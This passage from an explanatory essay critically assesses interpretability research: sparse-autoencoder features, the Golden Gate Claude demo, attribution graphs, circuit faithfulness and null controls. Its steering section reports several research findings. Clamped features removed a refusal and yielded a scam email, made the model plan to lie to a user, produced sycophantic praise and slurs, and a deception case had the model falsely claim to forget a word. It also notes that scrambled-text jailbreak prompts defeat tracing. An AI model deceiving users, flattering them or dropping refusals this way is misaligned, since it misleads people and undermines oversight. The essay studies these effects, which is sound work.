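Unlike the four opening features, these results support a general claim, because nobody hand-picked the cases. But neurons are a weak baseline. If the superposition hypothesis is right, any method that partly separates concepts should score higher. Templeton and colleagues use the scores to compare features with neurons and do not state what share of features meets a fixed standard. The results therefore show that the average feature is clearer than the average neuron, but not how many features are as clear as the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

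### Steering examples and their strengths

The team also steered with many of the features it displayed. The most careful case concerned errors in code. One feature became active on a misspelt variable name, "rihgt", in a short Python program. To check whether this was specific to Python, the researchers tried C and Scheme, and the feature was active there too. They then put the same misspelling in an English sentence to see whether the feature detected typing mistakes in general, and it was not active. The feature was also active on division by zero and on invalid inputs.

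When they clamped the feature to three times its maximum activation, the model produced an error message for a program that had no bug. At minus five times the maximum, it responded to a program with a real bug by giving the output that correct code would have produced. When one extra prompt symbol was added to the end of the text, it rewrote the program without the bug, although they warn that this last result depended on the details of the prompt.

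This is good qualitative research, because each test could have counted against the label, and the English sentence did rule out one reading of the label. Leavitt and Morcos asked for roughly this kind of testing, though they would also want to know how many other features would pass.

Other examples came with much less testing. The table lists some of them, including most of those related to safety, and gives strengths as multiples of each feature's maximum.

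| Feature | Strength | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Transport infrastructure | 5 | Mentioned a bridge where it otherwise would not |
| Unsafe code | 5 | Wrote C code with a memory error |
| Gender bias awareness | 5 | Completed a sentence about a nurse with female pronouns only |
| Sycophantic praise | 5 | Called a user a genius for "inventing" a well-known saying |
| Secrecy | 5 | Planned in its written reasoning to lie to the user |
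| Scam emails | 10 | Wrote an email asking for $1,000,000 |
| Hatred and slurs | 20 | Alternated between racist abuse and condemning itself for it |
| AI assistant | −2 | Said that it was a person |

Without steering, Sonnet politely told the user that the saying "Stop and smell the roses" was old, but with steering it predicted that the saying would go down in history.

In Anthropic's public summary of the scam example, the model normally refuses to write a scam email but complies once the feature is active. In the paper's example, the user asks only for "an email asking someone to send money to me", which need not be a scam, and the unsteered model refuses. Steering removed the refusal and produced an email that reads like a scam, but a reader of the summary would probably imagine a more blatant request.

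The paper's case study on deception uses a prompt that reliably makes the model say something untrue. The researchers asked Sonnet to forget a word, and it claimed to have done so, although a network of this kind cannot erase a word from the conversation. A feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was among those active just before the answer. When the researchers clamped that feature at twice its maximum activation, Sonnet revealed the word and explained that it could not really forget. Clamping a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer.

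Templeton and colleagues say they might not have predicted that a feature for inner conflict would be involved, and a researcher building a probe for dishonesty could easily have missed it. But the case is weak evidence about detecting deception, because the researchers found the feature on the same prompt they used to test it. A useful detector would have to be active across many kinds of deception and inactive in honest conversations, including those about dilemmas.

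Templeton and colleagues found that the steering strength needed to produce interesting behaviour varied from feature to feature, and they usually experimented with values between minus ten and ten. The published examples were therefore selected by strength as well as by feature and prompt. The researchers don't report how many combinations they tried or how many did nothing useful, so the examples can't give a success rate. This matters less because they say the experiments were meant to check that features have the causal effects their labels suggest, not to improve steering for its own sake. Anthropic later measured steering more systematically.

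### Twenty-four hours with the bridge

In the paper's bridge example, the researchers asked Sonnet about its physical form. It ordinarily answered that it had none, but with the bridge feature set to ten times its maximum activation, it replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge and that its physical form was "the iconic bridge itself".

Two days after the paper appeared, Anthropic let the public try a version by clicking a bridge icon on the company's website. According to Anthropic's announcement, if a user asked for a love story, the chatbot was likely to write one about a car that longed to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day.

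Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, found Golden Gate Claude "absurdly fun and weird". When he asked it for names for a pet pelican, its first suggestion was "Golden Gate", for the bird's striking orange colour. Its recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels included instructions to wipe away any fog, pour the chocolate over the bridge and let it dry so that pedestrians could still walk across.

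A conversation saved by riceissa (2024), *golden gate claude, round 1*, shows that the chatbot's screen warned users not to expect "reasonable" responses. When asked who it was, the chatbot said it was Claude, an AI made by Anthropic, and was particularly fascinated by the Golden Gate Bridge. It did not claim to be a bridge. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the clamping strength for the public version. The milder answer may mean that the company turned the feature down from the paper's setting, or it may be ordinary variation between prompts.

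In one respect the demo was better evidence than the printed gallery, because users chose the questions even though Anthropic had chosen the feature. If the effect had appeared only on a handful of careful prompts, users would have found out within minutes. The demo therefore gave strong public evidence that this feature works across a wide range of conversations.

It was a weaker test of whether the chatbot remained useful. The pretzel recipe succeeded in mentioning the bridge but failed to help someone make pretzels. Users enjoyed such failures in a joke chatbot, and they chose which answers to post, so the conversations that circulated were another gallery, selected for being funny. Nobody published a count of all the conversations, which might have shown how often the chatbot mentioned the bridge and still did what the user had asked. Louapre later made that kind of measurement with an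 Eiffel Tower chatbot built on a smaller model.

The demo supports a narrow version of Anthropic's claim that it is beginning to understand how language models work. The researchers had labelled the feature based on the texts that activate it, and the label correctly predicted the effect of amplifying it in conversations where it would normally be inactive, a prediction that could have failed. But predicting the effect of amplifying one feature to an extreme shows only a modest understanding, and it leaves millions of other features unexplained.

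### What the authors wrote and what readers took away

Templeton and colleagues wrote that they had not shown that any features "are *actually* useful for safety", only that many seem plausibly useful. They cautioned against reading much into the existence of features for lying or seizing power, because a model can represent lying without doing it. When they asked Sonnet about itself, features for ghosts, entrapment and dangerous AI became active. They warned that this did not imply malicious goals, since a model might use its concept of dangerous AI to explain that it is meant to be harmless. They also thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding every feature, and estimated that finding them all would take far more computing power than training the model had.

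Anthropic's public summary included several of these caveats, among them the need to show that safety-related features can improve safety, but they come near the end, after a long run of successes. Anthropic also called the work the "first ever detailed look inside a modern, production-grade large language model" and argued that because steering changes behaviour, the features "are likely to be a faithful part" of how the model represents the world. In the paper's abstract, the researchers say they lack rigorous methods for judging whether the features faithfully capture the model's computations. These statements don't strictly contradict each other, since the features could be likely to be faithful even if no one can rigorously test them, but someone who read only the summary would come away more confident than someone who read the abstract.

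The press mostly kept the conditional tone. Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024) reported that researchers had mapped portions of the model's "mind", and that AI programs might some day be much easier to understand and control. VentureBeat's headline said the chatbot believed it was a bridge, but the article also reported that Anthropic considered the research very early and limited in scope. GZERO Media went further, reporting hope that companies "will soon have much more control over their creations", a view it attributed to the MIT professor Jacob Andreas. The paper doesn't support "soon", since it describes long-term aspirations and problems that would need new research to solve.

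Technical readers could overstate the result too. In his post on the paper, Willison credits Templeton and colleagues with extracting "millions of understandable features". The figure may well be right, since only about one in six of the 12 million live features would need to be understandable to make two million. But the researchers tested interpretability on random samples of about a hundred and reported that features were more interpretable than neurons, which does not establish how many features are understandable. Willison was hardly to blame, because Anthropic opens its summary by announcing that it had identified how "millions of concepts" are represented in the model.

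The demo also made it easy to credit sparse autoencoders with the ability to steer a model, which older methods share. Researchers had been steering language models for some time with directions computed from example texts, and Templeton and colleagues list this earlier work and describe their own as an extension of it. They added a much larger model and a way of finding directions without specifying the concepts in advance. People who chatted with the demo would have seen the steering, quite possibly for the first time, but neither of these additions.

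## Circuit diagrams and the prompts they leave out

Golden Gate Claude showed the effect of one feature, but a model's answer usually depends on many interacting features. In March 2025 Anthropic published two papers on tracing these interactions. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes and evaluates the method. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. The second paper presents most of its findings as simple diagrams, each using labelled boxes and arrows to explain one answer to one prompt.

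### From a model to a drawing

Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part, which processes the information at each token. The researchers trained a *cross-layer transcoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to predict the MLPs' outputs from their inputs. It uses a few hundred active features per token from a dictionary of 30 million. Substituting it for the MLPs gives a *replacement model*, built from features that people can try to label.

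The replacement only approximates the original model. In Ameisen and colleagues' tests on an 18-layer research model, their best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. They used only prompts that the original answered correctly with less than 80% confidence, so easy tokens did not inflate the figure.

To close the gap on a particular prompt, the researchers add back whatever the transcoder missed. These additions appear in the graph as *error nodes*, which influence other nodes but are themselves unexplained. The researchers also copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine the earlier tokens it takes information from. The corrected copy then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two reach the answer in the same way.

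With attention fixed, the strength of an arrow from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is a simple product:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activity of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. The total input to a feature is the sum of its incoming arrows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "Texas" feature receives 3 units from "Dallas", 1 from "state" and 1 from an error node. Its total input is 5, and the unit from the error node, a fifth of the total, is unexplained.

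Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program keeps only the nodes and arrows that most influence the answer. Pruning typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and, by the researchers' estimate, 20% of the behaviour the graph explains. On one prompt about an acronym, cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowered its completeness score from 0.87 to 0.70. The score measures how much of the input to important nodes comes from sources the graph accounts for.

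The researchers then label the surviving features by reading the texts that activate them, and group features with related roles into *supernodes* by hand. They tried automatic grouping, but no method covered all the groupings they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) is a later attempt to reduce this manual work. Grouping hides differences between features. In the Dallas example, one of the "Texas" features responds to Texan law and government, which have little to do with the prompt.

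The labels can also be wrong. Addition allows an unusually complete check, because the researchers could plot each feature's response to all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. The plots showed that they had made numerous mistakes when labelling from text examples alone.

The final drawing shows only the parts that the researchers find most noteworthy. It omits what they call "boring" features, such as those that indicate a prompt is about maths. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour the drawn parts could produce on their own, so the completeness scores apply to the pruned graphs and not to the drawings. Readers can inspect the fuller graphs online.

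### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey and colleagues introduce the method with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model could work out the state and then its capital, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. In the diagram, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while "capital" features activate features that promote naming a capital. Both paths lead to "say Austin". The diagram also contains direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two steps.

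Because the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers tested it by changing activations in Haiku itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features, left the "say a capital" features largely unchanged, and led the model to name other state capitals. When the researchers suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model gave answers that were not capitals.

In the most striking test, the researchers traced the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features stood for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and Haiku output "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked for places that are not US states, but some needed a stronger intervention.

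This is good evidence that Haiku uses an intermediate step on this prompt. If it had relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, replacing the state should not have produced the capital of the new one. The swap is much weaker evidence of how often Haiku reasons this way on other questions.

### When an intervention is a real test

Some interventions are almost certain to agree with the diagram. In the toy example, setting "Dallas" to zero lowers the input to "Texas" from 5 to 2, but this follows from the same connection strength that the researchers used to draw the arrow. Ameisen and colleagues say that, with attention frozen, such direct effects are "nearly forced to be confirmed", and at some settings they are guaranteed. A figure in which suppressing one box dims the next can therefore seem to confirm the diagram even when it provides no evidence for it.

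Checking whether the effect reaches later features is more informative. Weaker "Texas" features should also weaken "say Austin", but mechanisms missing from the graph could prevent this in the real model. Lindsey and colleagues give the most weight to changes in the model's output, and by that standard the Sacramento swap is a real test.

The researchers had some freedom in how they ran these tests. They often set features to negative multiples of their normal activity or injected them at well above their usual level. They typically tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect. But they chose their labels and groups before measuring the results, so they could not redraw a diagram to fit what they found.

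In a broader check on 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off every feature in the graph, not just interesting ones, and compared the effects on later features with the graph's predictions. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graph ranked all the effects correctly. Some of this agreement presumably came from direct effects that the method nearly guarantees. *DifFRACT* (2026) applied attribution graphs to image generators and found median correlations of 0.57 to 0.69 in a similar test.

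One layer after a change, activations in the replacement model and the real model had shifted in similar directions, but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. The long chains of arrows that make a diagram interesting therefore deserve more doubt than short ones.

### A quarter of the prompts

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples all come from that quarter, and the researchers call them "undoubtedly a biased sample". Disclosing the success rate makes the examples more informative, for the reasons given earlier. But the researchers chose the prompts and judged which insights were satisfying, so someone investigating an arbitrary failure in a commercial chatbot can't assume a one-in-four chance of success.

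The method tends to do badly when the hard part of a task is selecting what to attend to, because it copies attention patterns without explaining them. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when the Second World War ended and offered three years, labelled A to C. Haiku correctly chose B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature that responds to text following option B, but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers found many cases in which this limitation made their graphs "essentially useless".

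The method also failed on a request, written with scrambled spelling and capitals, for a program to steal passwords. Haiku refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. This failure is worrying because people who try to get round a model's safeguards often use unusual text like this.

The researchers see a "very significant likelihood" that the method would miss an important computation in a safety audit. Suppose, for illustration, that it reveals a quarter of dangerous mechanisms and never raises a false alarm. An auditor who starts out thinking a model has a 50% chance of being dangerous, and then finds nothing, should still put that chance at about 43% (0.375 / 0.875).

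Lindsey and colleagues defend their examples as existence proofs. They suspect, but don't guarantee, that similar mechanisms operate more widely. They also argue that qualitative investigations are "ultimately the best judge of a method's value", much as people judge a microscope by the discoveries it makes possible. The method surprised them. For example, they expected Haiku to improvise its rhymes but found signs of planning.

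This is a strong defence of the method as a source of hypotheses, since a researcher who expects a model to improvise has little reason to search for a plan. But a discovery supports the method only if it holds up, which researchers need to test on other inputs and other models.

### Planning in poems

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before Haiku wrote the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features there, Haiku wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. A similar intervention at other tokens did not change the ending. In this poem, at least, Haiku seems to have picked a final word early and written towards it.

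The researchers found features for planned words in about half the poems they examined. In the other half, Haiku may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked the right features. They also injected features for "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the injected word 70% of the time.

The 70% figure comes from a random sample, which makes it more useful than another hand-picked poem, but it measures how often an injected word controls the ending. Some of the published successes don't rhyme, such as a line ending in "green" after one ending in "light". Injection can evidently override the rhyme Haiku would normally plan for, so the figure can't show how often Haiku plans without injection.

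In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) looked for the same behaviour in the open Qwen-3 models, using 985 opening lines on 43 topics. Ameisen also worked on the original study. They distinguished forward planning, in which an early representation causes a particular later word, from backward planning, in which it also shapes the words in between to suit that later word.

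The larger models showed forward planning. Replacing the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those for another sound made the models produce the new rhyme about 40% of the time. That rate is moderate, but the models ordinarily rhymed correctly only about 60% of the time.

To test for backward planning, Hanna and Ameisen took the lines the model had written with and without steering and removed the last word of each. They then steered the model towards the new rhyme and let it finish both versions. If the model had built the steered line to suit the new ending, it should have rhymed more often when finishing that line than when finishing the unsteered one. The success rates were about the same. They conclude that planning several tokens ahead is rare even in the 14-billion-parameter model, although the larger models showed some hints of it.

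Haiku is a different model, so this doesn't refute the rabbit example. Results from other models are mixed too. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes to predict the coming rhyme and compared their accuracy at the line break with their accuracy one position later. Accuracy was higher at the line break by 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter Gemma-3 and by 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter version. *What's the plan?* (2026) found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that is active both on words rhyming with "night" and at the line break that follows them. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B responded to the words but showed no special response at the line break.

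The amount of information about a rhyme present at the line break therefore seems to depend on the model, and in Gemma-3 it increases with model size. As Hanna and Ameisen caution, probe results alone don't establish planning.

### The method on other models

Researchers have replicated the Dallas result in at least two other models. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from five organisations including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, found the path from Dallas through Texas to Austin in Gemma-2 2B, again alongside a shortcut. Their prompt was almost the same as the original, so the result shows that the path exists in a much smaller model, but not how often the model uses such a path on other prompts. They describe attribution graphs as "execution traces", which can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds numbers in general.

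Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide a more independent check in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, because they used the model's own neurons instead of a transcoder. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found small sets of neurons that map a city to its state, and steering these neurons changed the answer. This supports the original finding but weakens the case for using a transcoder, which takes a lot of compute to train, while the neurons are already part of the model.

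On a standard test of subject-verb agreement, Arora and colleagues found that circuits of about 200 neurons reproduced the model's behaviour almost perfectly on held-out sentences. Neuron circuits did about as well as circuits of the same size built from SAE features. Ameisen and colleagues had found transcoders substantially better than neurons on their own measures, so how well neurons compare probably depends on the task and on how researchers select them.

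*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, tested the method on a case with a partly known answer. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the language model GPT-2 Small should continue with a number above 11. Earlier researchers had found neurons in it that promote later years and suppress earlier ones. Goodfire built a graph from this one prompt and measured the most influential features with every possible starting year. Its researchers hand-picked clear or interesting features from these to present.

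Some features promoted larger numbers, which partly agrees with the earlier work. But one affected the prediction only when the starting year was 11. Another, the strongest influence on the answer "18", could promote 62 even when the war began in 1790. A diagram of the 1711 prompt would therefore be a poor guide to the 1790 one. Goodfire suggests that combining several prompts might give a cleaner circuit.

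### Whether a circuit survives a change of test

Many older circuits cover a whole task instead of one prompt, so researchers can score them on many inputs. The standard case is a circuit that researchers published in 2022 for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence such as "After Priya and Tom left the office, Tom handed the keys to", the model should continue with "Priya". Researchers test a circuit by disabling the rest of the model and measuring its *faithfulness*, the share of the original behaviour that survives:

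$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is how strongly the model favors the right name over the wrong one. $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit with everything else disabled, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component disabled. If $m$ is 4 for $M$, 3 for $C$ and 0 for $\varnothing$, the circuit is 75% faithful.

The score depends on what "disabled" means. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) shows that small changes in how components are disabled can alter scores considerably, with the indirect-object circuit as an example. A researcher can set the other components to zero or to their average over similar sentences. The averages still carry the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to select the right name. With zeros, it must also determine that a name comes next. Both tests are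 reasonable, but they measure performance on different tasks, and a reader can't tell from a single percentage which test was used.

The circuit itself can also change with the data. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) repeated automated circuit discovery on resampled data and compared the results using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.561 for randomly resampled prompts and 0.799 for paraphrased ones. Two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72 at the lower figure and 89 at the higher. Circuits were less stable in larger models.

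Better discovery methods may reduce some of this variation. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) proposes one that gives more stable circuits on resampled data, with about the same faithfulness. It also finds that different sentence templates for a task activate distinct circuits, and recommends studying each template separately. A circuit found with one set of templates may therefore not show how the model handles the same task when it is worded differently.

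An attribution graph for a single prompt depends on the analyst's choices, even though there is no sample to redraw. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) examined such choices for task circuits in GPT-2 Small, including how to disable components and how to measure the result. On one task, defensible choices produced circuits with an instability score of 0.27, compared with 0.42 for random circuits of the same size, so the circuits do contain real information. But their functional agreement was only 0.015, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

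*CIRCUS* (2026) proposes repeating circuit discovery under many settings and counting how often each connection appears. It treats the connections that persist as the core of the circuit and the rest as contingent or as noise. So far the evidence for this approach comes from short factual prompts run on models with one to two billion parameters.

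## Galleries checked against other data and untrained networks

The apparent meaning of a single neuron can also change with the data. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an early Google language model. Among 164,246 Quora questions, the ones that activated it most were about the meaning of songs, such as "Angel" by Eric Clapton. Among Wikipedia sentences, the top ones began with dates and concerned a football stadium, an air battle and a record contract. In a collection of novels, the top sentences described characters pulling a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase, pocket or coat. Someone who saw only the Quora questions would probably have concluded that the neuron responded to songs.

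### The same neuron on different texts

To find out how common this was, the researchers took 624,712 sentences from four collections and made sets of ten. Some sets held the top ten sentences for a randomly selected neuron, some held the top ten for a random direction in BERT's activations, and others held ten sentences drawn at random. Two annotators looked for a shared pattern in each set. They knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether the set held top sentences or random ones.

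| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

The patterns were mostly real, since random sentences produced far fewer of them. But random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, although there is no reason to expect BERT to use a random direction for one concept. The patterns also changed with the collection of sentences, and each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

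Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, and each collection occupies its own region, so a simple classifier could identify most sentences' collections from their activations. The sentences from a collection that lie furthest along any direction therefore tend to be close together and share a topic. The top ten can all be about songs even if the direction has nothing to do with songs in general. Annotators may also have imagined some patterns, since one reported about three times as many per direction as another.

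The study did find some directions with a consistent meaning. The researchers sorted sentences into five bands by a neuron's activity and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from band to band. Within a single dataset, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed this pattern, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only about 2% of pairs showed it in all four datasets, which is still far more than expected by chance. The researchers therefore advise testing an interpretation on several datasets.

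These results concern neurons and random directions, not the features of sparse autoencoders, which are meant to be more specific. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) scored labels for such features on randomly selected pieces of text, and the scores were significantly lower than when the top examples were included. The features still consistently beat the baselines, so the top examples had made the features look better than they were but did not account for their whole advantage.

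### Saliency maps from untrained networks

Testing an interpretation on new data shows whether it holds elsewhere. A *null control* tests whether a method produces equally convincing results where there is nothing to find, such as in an untrained network.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran such controls on the heat maps known as saliency maps. The simplest map is the gradient, which measures how much the network's score for a label would change if each pixel changed slightly. Other methods modify the gradient, often to make the picture cleaner. For example, guided backpropagation discards negative values as it works backwards through the network.

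The researchers replaced an image classifier's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, until every layer was random. The gradient maps changed, as did those from a coarser method called GradCAM. The guided backpropagation maps stayed the same throughout. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without using a neural network.

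One of several methods that gave a less obvious result multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient. Suppose four pixels have values (0, 0, 1, 1), where 0 is black background, and the trained network's gradients are (3, −2, 1, −1). The map is (0, 0, 1, −1). If randomising the weights changes the gradients to (−1, 4, −2, 2), the map becomes (0, 0, −2, 2). Both maps highlight the two bright pixels, because the black ones give zero whatever their gradients are, but the signs have reversed. In the real experiment, a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, but the correlation between the old and new maps, with signs included, fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. Someone inspecting the maps by eye could easily have missed this change.

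Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. Such networks can only memorise their training examples, so they do no better than guessing on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of handwritten digits.

A method that fails one control may pass another. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the weight-randomisation test depend on the images. Its researchers built tasks in which each picture held more than one object and only one of them determined the label. On these tasks, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps for a trained network looked clearly different from those for a random one. The images matter because a map that traces the only object in a picture will look right whether or not the network has learned anything, whereas a map of a picture with several objects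 can highlight the wrong one.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on open language models from the Pythia family, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several versions of each model with random weights. As a further control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of every word, including repeats of the same word.

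They then sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model wrote a label for each feature based on the texts that activated it most strongly. The model then read texts with certain words marked and used the label to judge whether the feature was active on those words. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked text above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

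In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to 0.5. The random versions did relatively worse in the smallest models, which agrees with Bricken and colleagues' finding that such scores separated trained from random one-layer models. Another team found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. The failure to distinguish trained from random models therefore depends on the size of the model and the kind of data.

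The examples help explain how a random network can score so well. One feature from an untrained model was most active on the word "trainers", and its top texts were about tennis coaches, medical training devices and Asics shoes. Another was active on "Stark" in the names of a Mississippi town, a lighting company and the superhero Tony Stark. The network had learned nothing about these subjects, but it turns the same word into similar numbers each time. Its random layers largely preserve this regularity, so an autoencoder can find it. Scores fell sharply in the noise control, which removed the regularity.

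Heap and colleagues had expected trained models to have more abstract features, and they looked for a measure that would show it. If $p_t$ is the share of a feature's total activity that falls on word $t$ in its top texts, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A feature active on only one word has an entropy of 0, while one spread evenly over eight words has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models, where researchers expect to find more abstract concepts, but stayed low in random models. Only the trained models had features that were active on many different words and still matched their labels well. The usual score could not show this difference between trained and random networks. Heap and colleagues say they do not claim that autoencoders find nothing extra in trained models.

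The Golden Gate Bridge feature would be hard to explain as an accident of this kind, because a random network has no obvious way to connect a photograph of the bridge with a phrase in Japanese. But readers who saw only the printed snippets could not have ruled out that the feature merely detected the words "Golden Gate".

### Random dictionaries on real models

Even if a trained model has meaningful features, an autoencoder may not find them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested this on artificial data whose true features they knew. They created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each artificial activation by adding about 20 of them. They then trained four autoencoder designs, each with 3,200 dictionary entries and a target of 20 active at once. These settings matched the data exactly, which researchers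 studying a real model could not arrange.

To measure success, they compared each true direction $\mathbf{f}_i$ with the closest direction $\mathbf{d}_j$ in the dictionary:

$$\text{Recovery}(\mathbf{f}_i) = \max_j \frac{\mathbf{f}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}_j}{\lVert \mathbf{f}_i \rVert\, \lVert \mathbf{d}_j \rVert}$$

A value of 1 means the autoencoder found the direction exactly. When all the features were equally common, three of the designs reconstructed about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. In one of them, BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features scored above 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features. It allows a fixed number of active features on every input, which may leave less room for alternative solutions.

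In a more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. All four designs reconstructed about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, while TopK recovered 43%. Nearly all of the recovered features were among the most common. A low figure such as 9% therefore does not apply to sparse autoencoders in general.

Good reconstruction can coexist with poor recovery because many sets of directions can add up to the same activation. In the earlier toy example, two different sets of features could rebuild the activation exactly, so the reconstruction error could not show which concepts the model had used. The artificial data omitted an important property of real text, where concepts are correlated, but Korznikov and colleagues think such correlations would only make recovery harder.

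They had no list of true features for real models, so they compared ordinary autoencoders with ones whose training was restricted. The *frozen decoder* keeps its dictionary directions at random values and learns only when to use them. The *frozen encoder* keeps random weights for detecting features and learns the rest. The *soft-frozen decoder* can adjust each dictionary direction, but only within a cosine similarity of 0.8 or more to its random starting direction. The table gives results for the BatchTopK design on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google.

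| Autoencoder | Variance reconstructed | Detecting a concept with one feature | Editing one fact without changing others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In the detection test, guessing scores 0.5. The editing test might try to change the country Paris is in to Japan while keeping its language as French. Its score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. On automated interpretability, the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.88 and the fully trained autoencoder 0.90. Even with a frozen encoder, about 30% of features scored above 0.7. One handicapped autoencoder had a feature that the researchers labelled as words for kindness and positive traits, which would fit well in a gallery.

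Korznikov and colleagues overstate these results when they say that their baselines match fully trained autoencoders. No single baseline matches on every measure, and the 0.69 and 0.73 in their summary come from different baselines. They also compared the variants over three training runs each, across three layers in two models. The fully trained autoencoders were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on reconstruction, 21 of 30 on detection and 20 of 30 on editing.

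The baseline that comes closest is also only partly random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of up to 0.6 to a direction at right angles to that starting point, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$, which leaves considerable room for learning. When the researchers tightened the limit to 0.95, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68, and freezing the directions fully gave 0.55. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would leave every other fact intact. Learning the directions therefore seems to matter a good deal on this test.

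The interpretability result is harder to dismiss, because a difference of 0.02 is small for a score that researchers often use to show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. The features in the handicapped autoencoders may still be meaningful, though. Unlike Heap and colleagues, Korznikov and colleagues studied trained language models, whose activations contain much real structure. A random direction can respond to some of that structure, and among 73,728 features, a few will track almost any common concept. Their experiment therefore tests whether a good score shows that training found the model's own concepts. They describe it as a criticism of current evaluation, not a rejection of sparse autoencoders.

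### What a failed control shows

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should make such controls routine. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity seemed to track the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, and the result disappeared under the usual correction.

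According to *Go Figure* (2025), the study's only figure shows the salmon's brain before the correction, which led many readers to misunderstand the message even though the text repeats it clearly. An image of the corrected result beside that figure would have helped.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a simple test. Researchers apply their method to the trained network and record a score, $T_{\text{obs}}$. They then apply it to $B$ randomised networks and count how many score at least as well:

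$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{T_{\text{random}} \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

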